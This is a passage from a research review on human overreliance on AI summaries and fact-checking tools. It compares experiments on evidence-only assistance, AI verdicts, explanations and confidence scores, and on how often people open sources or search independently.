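Results from other studies are mixed on whether searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, although their initial ratings were already low. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people answered questions using web search and chat. The study found no evidence that those who verified more extensively were more often right, particularly on the harder questions.

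### More searching by machines

Automated fact-checkers also gain little from extra searching. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave 293 claims to software built on a small language model and compared a single search with several procedures that let the software search again. In the first test, the software searched small collections of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. One search found all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The more elaborate procedures called the language model two to nine times as often and were not consistently more accurate. The researchers expected this because they had designed the test to leave almost nothing for a second search to find.

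In the second, more informative test, the software had to search all of Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages, or large archives of webpages. A single search now missed some of the marked evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, so a second search could have helped. The two procedures that added follow-up searches found all the marked evidence for at most three more claims in any of the three sets. One of them gained one to four points of accuracy in a repeat run. A procedure that let the model choose its own searches was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search on 714 new claims, a difference that could be due to chance.

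These results come from software, and a small model that issues more queries is a poor guide to what a person learns by opening a document and reading it. One result may still apply to people, because it concerns judging evidence rather than finding it. In the first test, the single-search software got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases it had all the marked evidence. People misjudge evidence too, so even a reader who opens the right source may not catch the error.

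### What readers don't know

To apply the rule, a reader needs to know roughly how often summaries are wrong, and few readers do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that users overestimate what language models know. Readers who skip the sources have little chance to correct that impression, because they rarely find out when a summary was wrong. Participants in the maze experiments, by contrast, had practised with the AI first and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct.

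Misjudging *p* can lead to large losses, especially when a reader underestimates it. Suppose the loss from a mistake would be 20 times the effort of a check, with *q* and *r* as before. A reader who thinks that 10% of summaries are wrong will skip the sources. If 30% are actually wrong, the reader forgoes a net gain of 2.5*c* with each skipped check. A reader who thinks that 30% are wrong when only 10% are will check, and lose 0.5*c* each time. At these stakes, a reader who is unsure of the error rate should lean towards checking.

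An accurate average can mislead as well, because errors may cluster. Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries concern easy claims and are wrong 5% of the time, while the other 20 concern hard claims and are wrong 30% of the time. The average is still 10%. A reader who knows only the average, and who loses 20*c* from each mistake, will check nothing. Checking only the 20 hard claims would bring a net gain of 50*c*, whereas checking all 100 would bring a net loss of 50*c*. The reader does best by checking only the hard claims, but must be able to recognize them.

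Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, cite experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. They also cite evidence that people check less carefully when they are short of time or the task is complex, which is often when errors are most likely. Telling people where an AI tends to fail may help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study in which people caught more errors after reading such a description.

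Clustering does not always favor checking, though. Soon after a false story appears, a summary may be wrong because reliable sources have not yet covered the story, and a search may mislead for the same reason. In that case *p* and *r* are both high and *q* is low. The reader may do best to leave the claim unsettled, an option the rule does not include.

Even a reader who knows *p* may count only part of the loss, because someone who repeats a false claim bears little of the harm it does to others. Huang and colleagues model this problem for a worker who can hand a task to an AI, check its output or do the task alone. In their numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so handing the task over unchecked lowers the worker's average payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, which is worthwhile if it saves more than 1.4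 units of effort. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, so the same decision lowers the employer's average payoff by 0.10 × 26 = 2.6, and the employer benefits from only 30% of the effort saved. If the task takes 3 units of effort, handing it over leaves the worker 1.6 better off and the employer 1.7 worse off.

In the model, workers who are good at spotting errors choose to check the AI's output, and the employer can then gain too. The harm comes from workers who are poor at spotting errors, because checking is not worth their effort. Overestimating the AI adds to the harm. A worker who believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time will see unchecked delegation as worthwhile for any task that takes more than 0.7 in effort, which is half the true threshold.

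## The case that the verdict does the harm

Most summaries both present evidence and give a verdict on it, but neither case so far separates the two. On a third view, helping readers find evidence is mostly safe because they still have to reach their own conclusion, while giving them a verdict is riskier because they can adopt it without examining anything. If so, a tool can shorten the evidence a good deal without doing harm if it leaves out the verdict. Two experiments on AI-assisted checking support much of this view. They also suggest that a verdict does the most harm when it comes with reasons or a confidence score, and that it can still raise overall accuracy if the tool is seldom wrong.

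### Gathering information and deciding

The view draws on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four kinds of work a machine can take over: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each kind to a different degree. A hospital system might only flag unusual readings, or it might also diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump.

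The theory predicts that more automation helps while the machine works and hurts when it fails. As Irons and colleagues summarize the research, people often do better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it decides for them, they disengage from the task, know less about the situation, and become less able to notice the machine's errors. Someone who still has to decide must keep looking at the evidence, so they may notice what is wrong.

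In fact-checking, searching the web is information acquisition, and weighing the results is analysis. A verdict is harder to classify. "This claim is false" is a finding about the world, like a diagnosis, so it arguably belongs with analysis. The action would be to repeat the claim, correct it or leave it alone. In most experiments, though, participants only have to mark claims true or false, so the tool's verdict is also a recommended action. An editor who reads a verdict still has to decide what to print, and may stay more alert than a participant who only has to copy it.

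Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the theory in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supported the predicted trade-off, but the participants in 14 of those were students. They looked separately at the other four, which tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. In these five experiments, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no clear difference three times. It never reduced people's awareness of the situation where researchers measured it, and the nuclear operators' awareness improved. However, few of the five tested what happened when the automation failed, the part of the theory most relevant to errors in summaries.

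Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the theory may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Judging single sentences in an online study is much closer to those tasks than running a reactor is, so the theory may fit fact-checking experiments better than it fits a newsroom.

### Paragraphs or an explanation

Irons and colleagues use the theory to interpret their results. In their wildlife experiment, people judged AI-extracted answers about points such as where a study took place or what it recommended. They could consult either the full article, three paragraphs that a search algorithm had matched to the answer, or an AI explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had produced these by asking the same AI system for plausible falsehoods.

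| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

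The last two rows follow from the first two. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy gives the catch rates, as before. Adding the two instead gives *h*, the share of right answers that a group accepts, because the errors caught cancel out:

*h* = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4

The figures in both rows are approximate because 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If 28% or 32% of a group's answers were wrong, its catch rate would change by about two percentage points at most.

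Irons and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on wrong answers directly, and the results fit the derived figures. The explanation group did significantly worse than both others. It scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the paragraph group, so the paragraph group caught the most errors by this measure too.

The paragraphs and the explanation both spared people from reading the article, but only the explanation sharply reduced the number of errors they caught. This supports the view that shortening does little harm by itself. The experiment by Roitero and colleagues supports it too, since people were about as accurate with webpage summaries that gave no verdict as with the full pages.

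Accuracy hardly differed between the groups for short answers, such as a location. But when answers drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, readers of the explanation were significantly less accurate than readers of the article. They also accepted far more of these answers than either of the other groups. People may have relied on the explanation most where checking took the most work, as expected if overreliance is a way of saving effort.

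The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had supplied the answers, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs. Across all groups, people who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that this could become a cycle in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI is reliable and then check less carefully.

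But the test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct, so participants mistook a defence of the answer for a check. An AI allowed to disagree would presumably have exposed more of the false answers, so the 40% catch rate is weak evidence of how people would do with a typical tool. The paragraphs may also have had an advantage, because the algorithm searched for text that matched the answer. If the answer was made up, it may have found little that fitted, and readers could take that as a warning.

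The explanation group also differed from the others in two ways, because they received the AI's reasoning and verdict but couldn't read the source. Researchers have to vary these two differences separately to find out which one caused the harm.

### Ten kinds of help

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of online workers, about 72 in each, who judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. One group had no assistance. Another saw only a fact-checking tool's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotations the tool had selected (evidence-only assistance). Six groups saw different combinations of the tool's reasoning (with the evidence), verdict and confidence. The last group saw a debate between two versions of the output. All participants could search the web themselves, and those with the tool saw repeated warnings that it might mislead them.

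The main results concern 280 sentences on which the tool was least certain. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs that failed a format check and took the most common verdict among the rest. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, and it was 62% or less for these sentences. The verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, which made the tool less accurate than unaided people.

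| Help given | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

If people were right 69.8% of the time overall and 86% of the time on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right, their accuracy on the rest must have been about (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395, which gives the 45% figure. The full output therefore improved accuracy by about 15 points where the verdict was right and reduced it by about 16 where it was wrong, leaving little overall gain. Quotations and search results gave a smaller benefit of eight points, but did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

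Evidence-only assistance was the only kind that raised overall accuracy significantly. This result should be treated with some caution because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. The finding that the full output misled people is more secure (*p* < 0.001).

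In the debate, people saw one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not, and neither side could reply. The debate avoided overreliance but did not help people when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the tool to argue both sides and that the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. People may have ignored it. Si and colleagues also found less overreliance when people read arguments for both sides, but in their study the arguments clearly changed people's answers.

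Saving effort doesn't fully explain why the full output misled people, because a person can try harder and still find a bad argument convincing. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus seemed to slow people down whatever help they had, which suggests they were trying harder. Unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But workers who saw the full output without the confidence score still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided workers with the same bonus.

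Evidence-only assistance helped workers check claims better in this experiment, but they took longer with every version of the tool than without it, and longest with search results alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that people who saw quotations may have spent the extra time visiting the linked sites.

### Good evidence behind a wrong verdict

Evidence from a tool can help people, or at least not hurt them, even when the tool draws the wrong conclusion from it, probably because the evidence is often sound and the tool misjudges it. In tests of automated fact-checkers by Pavlíček and colleagues, most of the errors came after the software had already found all the necessary evidence.

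In one reported case, the software had all the relevant passages but wrongly gave the verdict "supported". An automatic safeguard then searched for a passage that backed this verdict, found none and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Someone who saw only the final verdict would have thought the question was open, although reading the passages could have settled it.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) documents a similar failure on claims with conflicting evidence. In one test, AI models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When a model wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, its list usually included evidence for the other side. This was less common with two open-weight models (models anyone can download), but it still happened in 27 of 58 cases for one and 13 of 37 for the other. In these cases, a reader could have learned from the list, but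 not from the verdict, that the evidence was mixed.

Evidence-only assistance protects readers when the tool finds good evidence but misjudges it, because they never see the tool's verdict. It does not protect them when the tool fails to find the right evidence. The 64.0% accuracy that Jain and colleagues found combines both situations, so people may have done well when the evidence was good and badly when it was poor.

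### Which claims go to people

The 280 uncertain sentences were a small part of the full set of 1,918. Jain and colleagues singled them out to divide the work between people and the AI. Under their rule, the AI's verdict stands if its confidence is above 62%. Otherwise, several people judge the sentence and the majority decides.

This arrangement was right on 89.3% of all sentences with unaided people and 91.3% with evidence-only assistance, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The AI's results imply that it was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and this part of the score is the same whoever judges the rest. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the AI would have been right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an unaided majority and 84.5% for a majority with evidence. These sentences make up just under 15% of the total, so the 13-point gain from evidence adds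 about two points overall.

Some of that two-point improvement may come from practice. To collect enough votes, the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part again in the test with evidence. In a later round, experienced participants without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice could account for as much as half of the improvement. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the results, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

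Dividing the work this way also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 uncertain sentences, and the other 125 or so were among the sentences where its verdict stood without review. Giving people better assistance cannot catch those 125. The method also depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy fairly well, as this tool's did.

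### Practised checkers

In that later round, Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of workers after they had gained more experience with fact-checking. Without help, they were now right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence-only assistance no longer made a significant difference. The full output significantly reduced accuracy, to 70.0%, when it included a confidence score, but had no significant effect without one.

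Experienced people can presumably find good evidence themselves, so they gain less from a tool that finds it for them. They also have more to lose from a weak verdict, because they were right on nearly three quarters of these sentences and the AI on three fifths. Letting it change their minds would usually make them do worse, yet they evidently had not learned through practice to ignore it.

The result supports the view that verdicts cause the harm, but it weakens the case for evidence-only assistance as a lasting remedy. It also bears on Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to the theory. If that objection applied to fact-checking, skilled people might cope better with a fallible verdict, but these workers did not. However, they were online workers judging single sentences, and some had already seen other versions of the tool because the researchers let people join more than one group. Professional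 fact-checkers might respond differently.

### How often the tool has to be wrong

Both experiments included far more errors than a good tool makes. Irons and colleagues made 30% of the answers wrong, and the AI was wrong on almost 40% of the sentences in the main analysis by Jain and colleagues. This matters because right verdicts improve people's accuracy but wrong ones reduce it. The table shows estimates of people's accuracy at other error rates, assuming they would handle right and wrong outputs as they did in the experiments.

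| Help given | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife articles: three paragraphs | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Wildlife articles: AI explanation | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| AI-written sentences: search results and quotations | 78% | 75% | 73% |
| AI-written sentences: evidence, reasoning and verdict | 82% | 76% | 70% |

In both experiments, people do equally well with either kind of help when the tool is wrong about 26% of the time. Above that rate, they do better without the verdict, and below it they do better with it. The close agreement between the experiments is partly luck, given how much the tasks and tools differed. The assumption is also strong, since people might trust a tool more as it improves and then miss an even larger share of its errors. Still, the direction fits another result from Jain and colleagues, who found that some of the fuller kinds of help worked better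 than evidence alone on sentences where their AI was more confident, and so more often right.

People who defend relying on summaries can therefore accept much of the evidence against verdicts. If a tool is wrong one time in ten, a verdict would raise average accuracy by several points, though the reader would still miss more of the errors than without one. Leaving out the verdict makes most sense when the tool is unreliable on the claims being checked, or when missing one error would do much more harm than wrongly rejecting several true claims.

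### Verdicts without reasons

The results for people who saw only a verdict are a more direct problem for the third view. These people did significantly better than unaided people when the AI was right, and worse, but not significantly so, when it was wrong. The same was true of people who saw the reasoning and evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues found clear overreliance only when the verdict came with a confidence score, or with evidence and reasoning.

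This does not establish that a bare verdict is harmless. Accuracy on claims the AI got wrong also fell in the groups without a significant result, and at least one of those groups seems to have narrowly missed the usual threshold. With about 72 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jain and colleagues also compared each group with unaided people, and that comparison does not show that a bare verdict misleads people less than one with a confidence score.

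If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that a bare verdict gives readers little reason to believe it. They still have to ask why the tool reached it, and they may look for the answer themselves. Reasons seem to answer that question, and a number such as "65%" can make the verdict look measured even when it signals doubt. On this account, the harm comes from presenting the verdict and the reasoning together, and neither does much harm alone.

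The AI researcher Tim Miller has made a broader criticism of systems that "recommend and defend" an answer. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), he contrasts them with what he calls evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each possibility and recommends none. Such a system does more than a search engine because it analyzes the evidence, but the user makes the decision.

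*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments on this approach. People who saw how the evidence bore on each possible answer decided more accurately and overrelied less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. They also made better use of the AI than people who received only an explanation and had to infer the answer from it. A tool can apparently help with analysis without causing much overreliance, as long as it does not recommend an answer.

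### Choosing the evidence

Evidence-only assistance still leaves important decisions to the AI. The tool that Jain and colleagues tested chose the search terms, read short extracts from the results and selected the quotations. Accurate quotations don't show a reader what the tool left out, and even their order may influence the reader. Warren and colleagues caution that cherry-picked evidence can be highly persuasive. A one-sided selection can lead a reader to a conclusion as surely as a verdict can, and the reader may feel more certain of it because it seems to be their own.

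Neither of the two main experiments tested this directly. Jain and colleagues built their tool to look for evidence both for and against each claim and also let people search the web, which may have limited the damage from a poor selection. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with the three paragraphs could not look any further, which may have led them to reject more right answers. They rejected about 16% of them, compared with 9% among people who had the full article, and their acceptance rate fell furthest behind on answers that drew on several parts of the text. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

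## Do people with a summary open fewer sources?

A reader can catch an AI tool's mistake by opening the sources behind its answer or by searching for others. In experiments that vary how full the summary is, people given fuller ones tend to open fewer sources, although the drop ranges from large to barely detectable. It is less clear that they make more mistakes as a result. Independent search is harder to study because researchers have to let people leave the experiment and track where they go. The little evidence available suggests that people who check an AI's answer mostly search elsewhere instead of opening its links.

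### Documents one click away

Warren and colleagues made source checking easy by putting two documents per claim one click away. They recruited 208 paid participants through Prolific and showed each of them eight claims with an AI verdict and a certainty score. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw a verdict explanation, which gave reasons for the verdict, another saw an uncertainty explanation, which gave reasons for the score, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and score. Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

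| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (out of 7) | 5.70 | 5.59 | 5.76 |
| Decisions that people said they based on the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |

The drop in the first row is large and statistically significant. But that row counts only people who opened all 16 documents, so someone who skipped one document counts the same as someone who skipped them all. The explanations made complete checking less common, but only three of the 208 participants opened no documents.

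### Fewer documents but similar decisions

The experiment supports the concern that people with a summary check less, but the groups did not differ reliably in how often they used wrong predictions or in how confident they were. People with a verdict explanation used slightly more of both the wrong and the right predictions than people without one. In both groups, people were about 37 percentage points more likely to use a right prediction than a wrong one.

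One likely reason is that the explanations quoted the passages behind the verdict and named the document each came from, so a reader could check the important passage and leave the other document closed. People with explanations reported using the evidence about as often as people without them. Part of the drop in opening documents may therefore have come from readers saving effort without losing much, as people who defend relying on summaries would expect.

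The result is still weak evidence that explanations do no harm. Each group made about 276 decisions about wrong predictions, so the four-point difference between the verdict explanation and no explanation has a margin of error of at least eight points. A true increase of 12 points would fit the data. Participants who chose more research had not always spotted an error, and no group judged the claims without the AI's verdict, so the results can't be compared with unaided judgment.

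Opening the documents was also not enough to prevent overreliance. Even in the group where 83% of participants opened them all, people used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

### Reasons for being uncertain

Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to be the most useful because they point out conflicts in the evidence. To create these explanations, software finds passages that agree or disagree with the claim or with each other. A language model then describes how each passage raises or lowers its certainty.

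The explanation for the windmill claim cited the first document's headline, which denies the claim, as a reason to be more certain that the claim is false. It then cited the words "never generate" from the same headline as a reason to be less certain, because they matched the wording of the claim. Some participants found explanations like this contradictory and confusing, while others used them to decide when to trust the AI less. People who saw uncertainty explanations followed the fewest wrong AI predictions, but the difference could be due to chance.

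The certainty score had a clearer effect. Participants used 63% of predictions when the score was above 50% and 47% when it was below, and they were more confident in their decisions when it was high. In this experiment the score could not help them tell which predictions were right, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

### Links to other websites

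In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the sources were on other websites, and people opened far fewer of them. The 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Half of the answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to three webpages. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web themselves.

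People opened at least one link for about 28% of answers without an explanation and 24% of those with one, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no more likely to open a link when the AI was wrong. Whether they checked depended much more on the person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Those 45 people accounted for 57% of all checked answers.

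When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have opened more links, so the difference does not show how much the links helped. Most people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the pages were generally accurate. This was partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

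Adding links to answers with no explanation raised people's average confidence from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7 when the AI was right and from 4.9 to 5.4 when it was wrong. People left most of the links closed, so much of that increase probably came from seeing that sources existed. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible. Links still made people more discerning overall. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and agreement with right ones rose from 67% to 73%.

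The explanations did more harm here than in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. When links were available, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, and agreement with right answers from 73% to 80%. An explanation may mislead people less when most of them compare it with the evidence. But the two experiments also differed in the questions, the explanations and the decisions people had to make, so the comparison is only suggestive.

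### Asking the AI again

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with ordinary search. The 90 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of five tasks, they had to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without sources, so they had nothing to open and could check an answer only by asking again.

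People using the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine, and made fewer queries (1.9 against 2.5). The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks. For the fifth, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong by giving the figure with the seats up instead of folded down. On that task, 47% of the AI group chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search group.

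Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none of them asked again about the figure. The other 24 received correct answers, often because they had phrased the question in their own words or split it into several queries, so they never had to notice the error. For example, all 11 people who made four or more queries got accurate information.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers tested a warning that marked a number in red if the language model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For one group, the tool also marked the other numbers in green. On the task where the AI tended to be wrong, accuracy was 26% with no highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the red marks and asked again. Among people who began that task by asking for the full comparison,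 15 of the 31 with highlighting made a meaningful follow-up query, and no more than two of the 19 without it did. Follow-up queries were less common on an easier task, where the first answer was usually right.

People will evidently check an answer if they can see which part of it is doubtful, but the researchers designed the study so that checking would work. The AI had the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult task, so asking again usually fixed the mistake. A real tool might repeat its error or be wrong without showing a low probability. The tools were also early ones from 2023, and participants complained that they cited no sources.

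### Searching elsewhere

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants were free to check the answers by questioning the chatbot further, pressing a button that opened Google's results for the question, or using any other website or AI. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

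Over the six questions, 87% of participants checked in at least one of these ways. That figure overstates how many looked for outside evidence, because it includes people who only sent more messages to the same chatbot. About 28% never opened any other page. On a typical question, roughly 63% opened at least one other page, although in some cases this may have been only the list of search results.

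Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of visits to pages that were not AI tools, or about 20 visits across nearly 1,200 answers. They searched independently, so a study that counted only clicks on the supplied sources would have missed almost all of this activity. Warren and colleagues and Kim and colleagues told participants not to search elsewhere, so their experiments could not show how much people would search on their own.

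Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary webpage for every question and 63 never opened one, a split similar to that for links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who visited more ordinary webpages were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources disagree. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is dolphins, but many pages give elephants because a later study of them became better known. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but an individual did no better on the questions where they used such tools more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who consults a second AI rather than from the tools.

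The chatbot's manner influenced people's answers without changing how much they checked. For half of the participants, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to help further. This warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect was almost the same for right answers but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect for wrong answers because only that one was significant. Warmth did not significantly change people's accuracy.

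Everyone in this experiment had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one reduces independent search. Yazan and colleagues describe two studies that can. In an experiment with medical questions by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), people with an AI's answers reported consulting other sources less often than people without AI. They were also less accurate. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that people using ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse on the task.

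### AI summaries in search engines

When a search engine shows an AI summary, it also shows ordinary results on the same page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. The records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*.

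These figures come from people's normal browsing, which no experiment can fully imitate, but they do not show how much of the difference the summaries caused. Google does not add summaries at random, and if it adds them mainly to searches with a short factual answer, people might have clicked less on those searches anyway. Most searches are also not attempts to check a claim. People seldom clicked even without a summary, so summaries often replace just a glance at a list of results.

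In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 30 social scientists and students to search for publications and data for up to ten minutes, once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without. Participants opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They were also slightly, but not significantly, more confident about which results to explore when they had the summary. With the summary, the number of results opened fell when participants searched for a topic they knew but rose a little when the researchers assigned the topic, which is another reason not to read much into the average.

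The task may explain why the effect was so small. Participants were looking for documents, so the summary could help them choose which ones to open but could not replace them. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true may feel that the summary has already answered the question. The display may also have limited the effect, because participants saw only the first four lines of the summary unless they expanded it, which they seldom did.

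The table compares how often people opened sources with and without a summary, or with a fuller and a shorter one.

| Study | What the researchers counted | None, or a shorter one | Summary, or a fuller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | People who opened every document | 83% | 55–57% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers for which people opened a link | 28% | 24% |
| Schott and colleagues | Results opened per session | 4.67 | 3.83 |
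| Pew Research Center | Searches with a click on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |

People opened fewer sources in all of these cases, but only Warren and colleagues both assigned people to groups at random and found a statistically significant difference. In contrast, Schott and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2025) in which Google's summaries attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked on results.

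### Why the rates differ so much

The numbers in the table differ more between studies than between people with and without a summary. Effort probably explains much of this. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the researchers chose the documents, and participants could open them without leaving the screen. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to visit another website and find the relevant passage. Those who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. This explanation fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking took less work. But nobody has tested it by keeping the claims and documents the same and changing only the effort of opening the documents.

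The instructions and setup of both studies also gave participants hints to check sources, which people using a search engine at home don't get. Warren and colleagues asked participants after every claim what they had based their decision on, with "evidence" as one of the options, and this may have reminded them to open the documents. Their task also offered "do more research" as an alternative to using the AI, which suggests that the AI might not be good enough. Yazan and colleagues put a search button on every page, and their participants had just installed software to record the websites they visited.

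Trust seems to explain differences in checking between people in the same study better than it explains differences between studies. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less and the explanations more. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other webpages, but more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot whose answer they were supposed to be checking. However, both teams measured trust after the task, so some people may have lost trust because they checked and found mistakes.

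Paid studies often give participants a financial reason not to check sources. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, whatever their answers, and the typical participant took about 15 minutes. Someone who spent an extra minute checking each of the four answers with links would have earned roughly $11.70 an hour instead of $14.70. Leaving the links closed was sensible in a paid task, and it may be weak evidence of how the same people would check a claim that mattered to them. Yazan and colleagues offered an accuracy bonus of ten pence per question, but this was worth only about half a minute of a participant's time. Pay cannot explain all the differences between studies, however, because Warren and colleagues also paid a flat fee and most of their participants opened everything.

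Almost all the experimental evidence comes from crowd workers, people who do small online jobs for pay. Warren et al., Kim et al. and Yazan et al. recruited participants through Prolific, as did Schott et al. for 29 of their 30 participants. Spatharioti et al. used Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers earn more per hour if they finish quickly, but they can lose future work if they seem careless. Spatharioti et al., for example, accepted only people with at least 2,500 approved jobs and a 99% approval rate. Such workers may follow instructions more closely than the public does. None of these experiments tested professional fact-checkers, who have to defend their verdicts and usually have their own routines for finding evidence.

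The way researchers select participants can also leave out the people who check least. Yazan and colleagues report that most people abandoned the survey after its introduction because they had to install the browser extension. The researchers then excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, for not making a meaningful effort. This is a reasonable way to remove careless responses, but it could also remove people who trust the chatbot completely, since they would behave the same way.

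## Does confidence rise more than accuracy?

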